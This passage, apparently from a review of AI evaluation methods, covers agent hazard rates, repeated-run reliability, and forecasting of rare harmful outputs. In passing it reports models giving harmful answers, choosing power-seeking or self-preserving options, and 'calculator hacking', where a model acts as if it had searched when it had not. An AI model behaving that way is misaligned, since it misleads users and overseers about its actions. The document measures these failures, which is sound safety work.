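Repeating each question explains little of the drop to 86%. Requiring four successes on the same question lowers the five models' average only from 96.9% to 95.5%, and the rest of the drop comes from requiring success on all four questions in a family. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon failed 4.4% of single attempts. If each attempt had failed independently with that probability, all 16 attempts would have succeeded in 49% of families. The actual figure was 80.5%, because the failures were concentrated on a few questions.

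Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong six times out of six. Asking such a question again doesn't help much, but rewording it may, since failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others. Switching models may help less than expected, since 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same question in one family about spatial reasoning.

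Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that earlier models had got wrong, so these failure rates don't apply to ordinary requests.

### Whether an agent's hazard falls during a task

The research organization METR measures AI agents by the length of task they can complete, where length means the time a human needs. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard per minute of human time. Success then falls exponentially with length $t$:

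$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of the one-day tasks would complete a quarter of the two-day tasks. The formula also implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them usually ruins the whole.

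In early 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull curve

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^k}.$$

The scale $s$ sets how long tasks can be before success becomes unlikely. The hazard is constant if the shape $k$ is 1, falls during a task if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant hazard because the estimate of $k$ was below 1 for every model. Ord puts the typical value at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans.

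Compared with a constant hazard, a shape of $k=0.6$ raises the predicted success rate on tasks twice as long as the 50% horizon from 25% to 35%. But it also predicts much shorter high-reliability horizons. If an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours, its predicted 99% horizon falls from nearly nine minutes under a constant hazard to about half a minute with $k=0.6$.

Ord (2025) warned in a footnote that if some tasks are harder per minute than others, averaging over them will make the hazard seem to fall. The same effect appears in the mixed group of deployments, with bad deployments in place of hard tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of success by task length are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

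METR's own curve has the form $S(t)=1/(1+(t/h)^\beta)$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ controls the steepness. Take the simplest case, $\beta=1$. Suppose every task has its own constant hazard $\lambda$, and these hazards vary between tasks with probability density $he^{-h\lambda}$. The average success rate on tasks of length $t$ is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,he^{-h\lambda}\,d\lambda=\frac{h}{h+t}=\frac{1}{1+t/h}.$$

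This is exactly METR's curve. Treated as the history of a single task, the curve has hazard $1/(h+t)$, which falls as $t$ grows even though each task's hazard is constant. Zhao shows that a mixture of constant hazards can produce METR's curve for any $\beta$ up to 1.

The hazard within each task could also be rising. Zhao gives each task a frailty $Z$ that multiplies its hazard, so its chance of success is $e^{-Z(t/s)^k}$. Any shape $k$ of at least $\beta$ can produce METR's curve exactly, given a suitable distribution of $Z$. Similarly, fitting a Weibull curve with shape 0.6 to the averages shows only that $k$ within tasks is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard ($k = 1$), the usual fit gave a shape of 0.53.

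### What a second run adds

In Zhao's model, the chance that two independent runs of one task both succeed is

$$\left(e^{-Z(t/s)^k}\right)^2=e^{-2Z(t/s)^k}=e^{-Z\left(2^{1/k}t/s\right)^k}.$$

The last expression is the chance that a single run succeeds on a task with the same frailty but $2^{1/k}$ times the length. When averaged over tasks, the pass^2 curve is therefore the ordinary success curve shifted towards shorter tasks, and the size of the shift gives $k$. If the hazard is constant ($k=1$), the chance that two one-hour runs both succeed is the same as the chance that one two-hour run succeeds. If $k=2$, it is the same as for one run of about 1.4 hours.

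For METR's curve with $\beta=1$ and a 50% horizon of one hour, pass^2 on one-hour tasks would be 33% if the hazard within tasks is constant and 41% if $k=2$. Running each task once would give a 50% success rate in both cases.

This method assumes that runs of a task are independent and that frailty has the same distribution for short and long tasks. Interpreting $k$ as a change in hazard during a task also requires what Zhao calls the *prefix assumption*, that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they made up a whole short task.

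Suppose 90% of runs complete a 24-step task. In the 48-step version, 70% of runs are still correct after 24 steps and 60% after all 48. An evaluator who records only final results sees 90% at length 24 and 60% at length 48. If both figures came from the same set of runs, a third of the runs correct at step 24 would fail by step 48. In the actual 48-step task, only a seventh of the runs correct at step 24 fail later.

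Zhao proves that if final results are compatible with the prefix assumption, no method that uses only those results can detect that the assumption is false. Final results can sometimes refute it, for instance if an agent succeeds more often on longer tasks. But if early steps are harder in longer tasks, the success curve usually becomes steeper and remains compatible with the assumption.

### The same steps in a longer task

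Zhao therefore tested the assumption directly with a chain of small calculations. The model receives a starting value and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplies its last result by the next number in one list and adds the next number in the other. A 24-step task is the first 24 steps of a 48-step task, so Zhao could compare the same steps at both lengths.

In the pilot, the open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such chains, eight times as a 24-step task and eight times as a 48-step task. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs (87%) and 573 of 800 long runs (72%). It did better on these steps in the short version of 65 chains and in the long version of 17, with no difference for the other 18.

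The test compares each chain with itself. If length made no difference, each chain's gap would be equally likely to favour either version. Zhao randomly reversed the signs of the gaps 20,000 times and found that chance alone would produce such a large average less than once in 10,000 times. Later experiments with new chains gave gaps of 9.5 to 14 percentage points.

Zhao repeated the test with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, using lengths of 48 and 96 steps because the model rarely failed within 24. The gap on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points. Some of the longer runs gave no readable answer, and Zhao had counted these as failures. Counting them all as correct still left a gap of at least 22.8 points.

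Much of the effect came from the length of the input. In a further experiment, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B lists of 48 numbers but asked only for the first 24 results. Lengthening the lists lowered success by 11.5 points, though it added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for 48 results instead of 24 made little further difference. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists accounted for about half of the gap, and asking for more results also had a clear effect. The longer lists also made Qwen3-8B write longer answers, so it may have had trouble finding the right number in a longer list or keeping track of a longer calculation.

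Zhao also checked whether the hazard rises *within* the long tasks, a check that doesn't require the prefix assumption. If the hazard is constant, a chain's chance of being correct after 48 steps should be the square of its chance after 24, so a 90% chance should become 81%. Averaged over the pilot's chains, the success rate after 48 steps was 49.5 points lower than expected under a constant hazard. So for at least some chains, more hazard accumulated in the second half than in the first. Frailty can't explain this result, because the calculation squares each chain's own success rate before averaging.

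When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. An operator could likewise split an agent's long job at a point where someone has checked the intermediate result. Without the check, the new task might start from an earlier mistake.

These experiments involve two fairly small models and one artificial task without tools. They show that the prefix assumption can fail badly, but not how often it fails for agents doing real work.

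### What METR's repeated runs show

METR ran many of its tasks several times with each model, so Zhao could apply the pass^2 method to two public releases of METR's data, which cover 170 and 228 tasks. Every confidence interval in the main analyses included values at which the hazard does not fall. Together with the proof about success curves, this result removes most of the reason to believe that the hazard falls during a task.

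The evidence for a rising hazard depends on the data used. Among models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the basic analysis pointed to a rising hazard for all five in the older release and nine of ten in the newer one. When Zhao excluded tasks with estimated times and kept only those METR had timed with human testers, the counts fell to three of five and none of ten.

Runs that METR launched together could also have shared a fault, which would make them agree more than independent runs would and make the hazard appear to rise. Zhao used only pairs of runs from different batches and found a rising hazard for all five models in the older release and for three of the five that could be tested in the newer one.

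All of these results rely on the prefix assumption. In the controlled experiments, making a task longer also made its early steps harder. If the same is true of METR's tasks, the method will exaggerate any rise in hazard. It therefore seems too early to say whether agents' hazards rise or fall during real tasks.

METR's curve can still predict the average success rate on a similar mix of new tasks, since that prediction doesn't depend on why the curve has its shape. The dispute matters more to an operator deciding whether to interrupt an agent halfway through a job and restart it from a checked result, because that decision depends on how the hazard changes within that job.

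### Groups and individuals in psychology

Psychologists face a similar problem when they use group studies to draw conclusions about individuals. In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (2018), Aaron Fisher, John Medaglia and Bertus Jeronimus compared variation between people with variation within each person over time, using six studies that had measured each participant many times. The averages agreed fairly well, but the variance was two to four times as large within individuals as between them. The researchers concluded that group statistics may describe individuals less accurately than is often assumed.

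Janne Adolf and Eiko Fried replied in 2019 that ergodicity is sufficient for generalizing from a group to individuals but not necessary. This holds for AI deployments too. Suppose a new set of instructions lowers every deployment's failure rate by one percentage point, from 20% to 19% for half of them and from 2% to 1% for the rest. The average falls from 11% to 10%. Neither average describes any single deployment, but the average drop of one point is correct for every one.

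An evaluator can't assume that an effect is equally uniform in practice. The same average improvement would result if the instructions lowered the worse deployments' rate from 20% to 16% and raised the others' from 2% to 4%. To find out, the evaluator has to measure the same deployments before and after the change and look at how much each one's rate changed.

### Repeats, checkpoints and paired lengths

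An evaluator can separate lasting differences from change over time by adding measurements one at a time. Each addition answers a different question:

| Measurement | What it can identify | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Several runs of each task from the same start | How much success rates differ between tasks, and pass^k | Whether the hazard changes during a run, unless the prefix assumption holds |
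| Separate blocks of tasks in each of several deployments | Lasting differences between deployments, and whether they fade | What causes the differences |
| Fixed checkpoints within each run | Whether hazard accumulates faster later in a task of that length | Whether the same is true at other lengths |
| The same task at two lengths, scored at a shared checkpoint | Whether being part of a longer task makes the early steps harder | Which feature of the longer task is responsible |

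The evaluator should choose the checkpoints before seeing any results and spread repeated runs over different times so that they don't all share one temporary fault. If running every task at two lengths is too expensive, the evaluator can randomly assign half of the tasks to each length. When Zhao split the pilot-sized sets of 100 chains this way after the fact, the length effect was still detectable in every split of one experiment and in 76% of the splits of another.

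To test whether batch size affects an agent that handles invoices, the evaluator might prepare 100 batches of 50 invoices and extend a copy of each to 100 invoices without changing the first 50. The agent would process both versions of each batch several times from a clean start, and the evaluator would record whether it had made any mistake by invoice 25, 50 and 100, then compare the two versions at invoice 50. If the agent does worse in the larger batches, the evaluator can give it all 100 invoices but ask it to process only the first 50. If the extra mistakes remain, the longer input is enough to cause them, and the operator can reduce them by giving the agent fewer invoices at a time.

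## Estimating rare failure rates from independent trials

If an agent processes thousands of test invoices without a mistake, its observed failure rate is zero, but this does not show that it will never fail. The evaluator can still calculate how high the true rate might be. The evaluator can also learn from the successes, because some come much closer to failure than others.

### What a clean record rules out

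Suppose each trial fails independently with probability $p$. The chance that all $n$ trials succeed is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible, the evaluator sets this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*, which is known as the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.1%. A system that fails 0.1% of the time would pass all 3,000 trials about once in twenty attempts, and a worse system would do so less often. The probability that the failure rate is below 0.1% also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

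*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a version for early clinical trials that lets researchers choose the confidence level. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes $\ln 100\approx4.6$.

The rule is common in drug safety, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975. The guide also warns that treating the upper limit as an estimate can make a side effect look more frequent than it is. For example, after thirty trials without a failure, the upper limit is about 10%, even if the system never fails.

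The limit also depends on how many failures are detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no adverse effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If an automated grader catches only half of an agent's failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 trials with no detected failures is 0.2%, not 0.1%.

### Three thousand trials on a hundred prompts

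Evaluators often run many trials by repeating a smaller number of prompts. Suppose that 1% of all prompts make a system fail a tenth of the time and the rest never do, so that its average failure rate is 0.1%. With 3,000 different prompts, the chance of seeing no failures is 5%, as the rule of three assumes. If the evaluator instead runs 100 prompts 30 times each, the chance is 38%, mainly because the 100 prompts may not include any that can cause a failure.

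The error is larger if the bad prompts make the system fail every time. The average failure rate is then 1%, and the evaluator still has a 37% chance of seeing no failures and reporting a limit of 0.1%. Repeating a prompt adds no information in this case, so the evaluator should count prompts instead of trials, which gives a limit of 3%. That limit holds however failures are distributed among prompts, as long as the 100 prompts are independent random samples of those the system will receive. The evaluator should likewise count tasks built from one template as a single task, because they may all miss the same weakness.

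Repeated sampling does help show how likely a particular prompt is to cause a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request. Most of these requests would have appeared safe in a single trial.

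### Forecasting from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these differences between prompts to forecast failures that no test has produced. The method starts with a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. The evaluator can estimate it by sampling many responses. If the behaviour is a particular sentence, the evaluator can instead directly calculate the probability that the model gives to that sentence.

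The next step is to turn each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p).$$

The score rises with $p$ and spreads out very small probabilities. It is about $-2.63$ for one in a million, $-2.22$ for one in 10,000 and $-1.53$ for 1%.

The evaluator then takes the ten highest scores and compares each with the share of queries that score at least as high. If $S(\psi)$ is that share, the method fits a straight line by least squares:

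$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

Extending the line gives the score that only one query in $n$ should exceed. Setting $S=1/n$ and solving gives

$$Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},$$

and reversing the transformation turns this score back into a probability, $Q_p(n)=e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the line gives an elicitation probability of one in a million for the one-in-100 query and one in 10,000 for the one-in-1,000 query. That is a rise of 0.41 in the score. If the score rises by 0.41 with each further tenfold increase in rarity, the probability is 0.2% for the one-in-10,000 query and 1.7% for the one-in-100,000 query. The evaluator therefore forecasts a query that fails about once in 60 attempts, although the worst queries in the test failed about once in 10,000.

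The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that largest value approaches one of three types. For the Gumbel type, the line is approximately straight among the highest scores. Jones and colleagues give only an informal reason to expect this type, based on how predictably language models improve with more training, so the case for the method depends mostly on how accurate its forecasts are.

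They forecast three quantities for $n$ queries with elicitation probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$:

| Target | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The largest of $p_1,\dots,p_n$ | $Q_p(n)$ |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$ | $1/n'$, where $Q_p(n')=\tau$ |
| Aggregate risk | $1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$, the chance of at least one bad response when each query gets one response | Simulated queries, using the line for the rarest and the test data for the rest |

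In the example, the behaviour frequency for a threshold of 1% is about one query in 51,000. Aggregate risk can be high even if the behaviour frequency and the risk from the worst single query are both low. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million elicitation probability, no single query is likely to produce a bad response, but the chance of at least one bad response is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

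Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which Anthropic had not yet trained to act as assistants. In most tests, the elicitation probability was the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing key information.

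When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the test and deployment sizes, the share was 72%. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries, not just the ten highest:

| | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
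| Average log error, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average log error, aggregate risk (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Average log error, behaviour frequency (1,000 test queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |

The log errors are in powers of ten, so 1.7 means a typical factor of 50 and 2.4 a factor of 250. An average of 1.7 seems large for a method that is within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 3,000. A developer who relies on one such forecast should allow for an error of that size.

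The probability of a fixed sentence is also only a proxy for harm, because a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 full responses to each query and looked for a key term. The average log error for worst-query risk was 0.17, a factor of 1.5. But the elicitation probabilities were much higher here and the largest deployment had only 10,000 queries, which left less room for forecast error.

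Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers under different system prompts, and their forecasts were again more accurate than the log-normal ones. They caution that answers to these synthetic multiple-choice questions may not reflect what the model does in open-ended situations.

### Where the line fails

Failures on real users' prompts have been harder to forecast. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

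They note that an accurate forecast requires the line to stay straight out to the size of the deployment and the test to include the kinds of query that will be most dangerous in use. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that usually defeats the model's safeguards. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and extending the line through them does not account for the trick. By the rule of three, a kind of query that is absent from 1,000 test queries could still make up 0.3% of the deployment.

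This may explain why the forecasts on WildChat were too low while those of Jones and colleagues were more often too high. They generated all the queries for a substance from one set of instructions, so their queries were probably more alike than those of real users. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that chance variation among the ten highest scores pushes the forecast upward on average. This bias would matter more when the test queries are representative.

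They address this by changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tuned a small model so that its highest scores followed the line, and the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to keep a password secret.

An evaluator can't easily check the straight-line assumption with a small test. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated a parameter describing how heavy the tail of a model's toxicity scores is. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise this parameter by 0.28, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Jones and colleagues avoid estimating the parameter by assuming a Gumbel-type tail. Zhou's results give that assumption some support, since the tails of all four models looked close to Gumbel-type after a suitable transformation, but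 Zhou measured the toxicity of single responses, not elicitation probabilities.

### Reaching rare outputs with fewer samples

Estimating the rate of a rare behaviour by sampling responses takes many samples. If a query elicits the behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000, an evaluator who samples 500 responses has a 95% chance of never seeing it. Angell and colleagues need fewer samples because they use *importance sampling*: they sample from an altered model that fails more often, then correct for the alteration.

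They make the unsafe version by partly removing an internal signal associated with refusing requests. To keep it close to the original, they can mix the two models' predictions or let the unsafe version write only the beginning of a response. They then give each harmful response a weight, which is the original model's probability of writing that response divided by the unsafe version's. If $q$ is the unsafe version and $h(x_i)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ responses is

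$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful response 20% of the time, and each of these responses is 2,000 times less likely under the original. About 100 of 500 samples from the unsafe version will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The estimated rate of harmful responses for the original is therefore $(100 \times 1/2{,}000)/500$, or one in 10,000.

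On the researchers' benchmarks, these estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This efficiency let them study how much wording matters by having another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more persuasive. One rewording of a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. An elicitation probability therefore applies to an exact wording and can be a poor guide to the same request in other words.

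Angell and colleagues then used the 7,725 rewritten requests to test forecasts on unseen queries. They put 30% in a test set and the other 70% in a simulated deployment. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the forecast chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

The forecasts closely followed the results in the simulated deployment. But the random split made this an easier test, because each request had 25 versions and nearly every request must have had versions in both sets. The forecasts were therefore mostly tested on new wordings of familiar subjects. The formula also gives a probability of zero for any threshold above the highest value in the test set, whereas Jones and colleagues designed their line to extend beyond that value.

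The two methods could be combined by using importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probabilities and the line to extend them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using a different sampling technique in the same way. Finding good unsafe versions of the model is still difficult. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), which compares ways of sampling rare behaviours, no earlier training method did better than collecting real examples and fine-tuning the model on them.

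Unlike Angell and colleagues, who need access to a model's weights, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only its responses. They generate random prompts, keep those with the most extreme responses, look for more prompts like them, and repeat. If each of four rounds keeps the top tenth, the last group represents one prompt in 10,000. They used this method to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long responses. But the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

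### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI has a more direct way to make test queries resemble real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. They used the share of bad responses to forecast how often the new model would respond badly after release. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

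Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

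A high correlation is easier to achieve when some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted rates no better overall than assuming that they had not changed from the previous model. But it beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

This method counts failures and doesn't extrapolate, so it can't estimate how often the rarest ones occur. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. By the rule of three, a million conversations without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate 30 times that high.

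### The same kinds of queries, each answered afresh

These forecasts all assume that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two distributions differ. They hope that for many kinds of risk, past queries represent future ones, so that developers can build test sets from earlier usage or a small trial release, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a new model and users may find new uses for it. Their largest forecasts covered deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test. They expect the linear trend to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

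The OpenAI results give some support to the argument from past usage. Williams and colleagues separated the sources of error for GPT-5.4 and found that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect simulation of the real environment, using an earlier model's conversations would have put the estimates off by a factor of at most about 2.5. But these were successive models in one product, and the researchers warn against assuming the same accuracy when a model gains new abilities or tools.

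The forecasts by Jones and colleagues and by Angell and colleagues also assume that the model answers each query without carrying anything over from earlier ones, so the order of the queries does not affect the formula for aggregate risk. This assumption is reasonable for a million separate users who each ask one question, but not for an agent that carries state from one task to the next. A forecast from 900 queries to 90,000 therefore covers a larger number of independent queries, rather than a longer run of one system.

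Replaying conversations relaxes this assumption a little, because the new model sees the earlier messages. But the old model wrote the earlier replies, so the new model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Williams and colleagues call their method a single-turn approximation. They report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but those experiments covered chat rather than months of work by one agent.

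Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate how much carried progress can change what an evaluator can conclude from a clean record. Suppose an agent must pass four stages to complete a dangerous task. An evaluator starts the agent ten times at each stage, and it never passes any of them. The evaluator wants to claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task.

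If the stages are equally hard, the 40 failed attempts are consistent with a chance of up to about 8.8% of passing each stage. An agent that returns to the beginning after every failure needs four successes in a row, so the claim holds for up to 169 attempts. If the agent instead keeps the stages it has passed, the claim holds for up to 10 attempts, because the four successes need not be consecutive.

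Even these limits hold only if the agent's chance of passing a stage never exceeds the tested value, whatever has happened before. If deployments differ permanently, the limits can fail even when the average is correct. For example, if the agent passes every stage in 1% of deployments and none in the rest, its chance of passing two stages in a row is 1%, not the one in 10,000 that independent attempts would give.

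## What a rare-failure estimate says about a long deployment

Suppose an evaluator estimates that an agent fails one task in 10,000 on average, and a customer plans to give it 10,000 tasks. The usual formula for the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^T,$$

where $p$ is the average failure probability per task and $T$ is the number of tasks. Here it gives 63%. But the same average is also compatible with a chance of 1%. And if the evaluator's trials never reached the conditions that develop in a long deployment, the true chance may be well above 63%.

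### One expected failure, three different risks

The formula is correct if tasks are independent and every deployment has the same failure probability. The chance that all 10,000 tasks succeed is then $0.9999^{10{,}000}\approx e^{-1}\approx37\%$, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

Now suppose that each deployment has its own lasting hazard, and that these hazards follow a gamma distribution with shape $a$, rate $b$ and mean $a/b$. When the shape is small, a few deployments carry most of the risk. For example, a shape of 0.1 and a rate of 1,000 give a mean hazard of one in 10,000. Half of the deployments then have a hazard below about six in ten million, while the riskiest tenth account for about 80% of all expected failures.

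A deployment with hazard $\lambda$ gets through $T$ tasks with probability of about $e^{-\lambda T}$. Averaging over the gamma distribution gives

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda T}\,\frac{b^a\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}}{\Gamma(a)}\,d\lambda=\left(\frac{b}{b+T}\right)^a=\left(\frac{1{,}000}{11{,}000}\right)^{0.1}\approx79\%.$$

So the chance of at least one failure is about 21%.

Finally, suppose that 1% of deployments fail one task in 100 and the rest never fail. The average failure rate is still one in 10,000. Over 10,000 tasks, a bad deployment is practically certain to fail at least once, since $0.99^{10{,}000}$ is about $10^{-44}$. A randomly chosen customer therefore has a 1% chance of seeing any failure, but bad deployments average 100 failures each.

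The expected number of failures per deployment is one in all three cases. It equals the chance of having any failure multiplied by the average number among deployments that have at least one, so when the chance goes down, that number has to go up:

| | Any failure in 100 tasks | In 1,000 | In 10,000 | In 100,000 | Average failures in 10,000 tasks, if any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All deployments alike | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | 1.6 |
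| Gamma hazards, shape 0.1 | 0.9% | 6.7% | 21% | 37% | 4.7 |
| 1% carry all the risk | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 100 |

Over 100 tasks, the three chances are similar because few deployments fail more than once. A customer with a short job can therefore use the formula without knowing much about how deployments differ.

### Why the formula can err in either direction

If the average rate is right, lasting differences between deployments always lower the chance that a randomly chosen deployment fails at least once. Suppose half of the deployments have a hazard of 0.5 in 10,000 per task and the other half have 1.5 in 10,000. Their chances of completing 10,000 tasks without a failure are 61% and 22%, which average 41%. If every deployment had a hazard of 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 37%. The average is higher with mixed hazards because the lower hazard raises the chance of a clean run by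 more than the higher hazard reduces it.

Clustering in time has a similar effect, because failures that come together leave longer stretches without any. Regular spacing has the opposite effect. A system that fails exactly once in every 10,000 tasks is certain to fail during this deployment. At the other extreme, if one deployment in 10,000 fails every task and the others never fail, the average rate is still one in 10,000, but the chance that a given deployment has any failure is only 0.01%.

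The average failure rate from trials is too low if the trials miss a condition that develops during use and makes failure more likely. Suppose an evaluator resets an agent before each task and measures a failure rate of one in 10,000. In deployment, the agent also has a one-in-10,000 chance at each task of saving a bad note, after which it fails 1% of tasks for the rest of the deployment. Over 10,000 tasks, a deployment averages about 3,700 tasks with the bad note and about 37 failures, and the chance of at least one failure is 86%. If the rate from the trials held throughout, the deployment would average one failure, and the chance of at least one would be 63%.

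A failure rate measured on fresh starts can therefore make the formula too optimistic. If the rate is a correct average over the whole deployment, the formula usually overstates the chance that a customer will see any failures and understates how many they will see if there are any.

### Failures that follow one another

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. Their reliability models usually assume that a program's successive runs fail independently. Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico (1994) call this assumption "often false" in *Modelling correlation among successive inputs in software dependability analysis*. One reason is that a control program's inputs change slowly, so an input that causes a failure tends to be followed by similar ones. A failure can also damage the program's internal state.

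Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, model this with a Markov chain. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of failing after a success and $\beta$ the chance of failing after a failure. The long-run failure rate is

$$\theta=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1-\beta}.$$

Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi conclude that assuming independence gives optimistic estimates if failures cluster. This is consistent with the claim that clustering lowers the chance of at least one failure, because the two comparisons hold different things fixed. Theirs keeps $\alpha$ the same and raises $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is one in 10,000 and $\beta$ is 90%, the long-run rate rises to about one in 1,000. A customer then has, on average, about ten failures in 10,000 tasks instead of one, while the chance of at least one failure stays at about 63%.

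If we instead hold the long-run rate at one in 10,000 and keep $\beta$ at 90%, $\alpha$ has to fall to about one in 100,000. The chance of any failure is then only 9.5%, but a customer who has any will have about ten. Trials that start from a reset roughly measure $\alpha$, so the warning about optimism applies to them. An evaluator who averages over long records measures $\theta$ instead, and will overestimate the chance of any failure if they assume independence.

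Some customers can tolerate an isolated mistake but not several in a row. If a system fails on an average of one task in 10,000 and the failures are independent, the chance of three consecutive failures somewhere in 10,000 tasks is about one in 100 million. In the clustered chain with the same average, the chance is about 8%.

Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill (2009), in *Estimating the probability of failure when software runs are dependent*, examined whether failures cluster in real programs. Indent, which tidies the layout of code, failed 27 of 152 tests. It failed 41% of the tests that followed a failure and 13% of those that followed a success. The compiler GCC failed 68% of the tests that followed three failures in a row and 4% of those that followed three successes.

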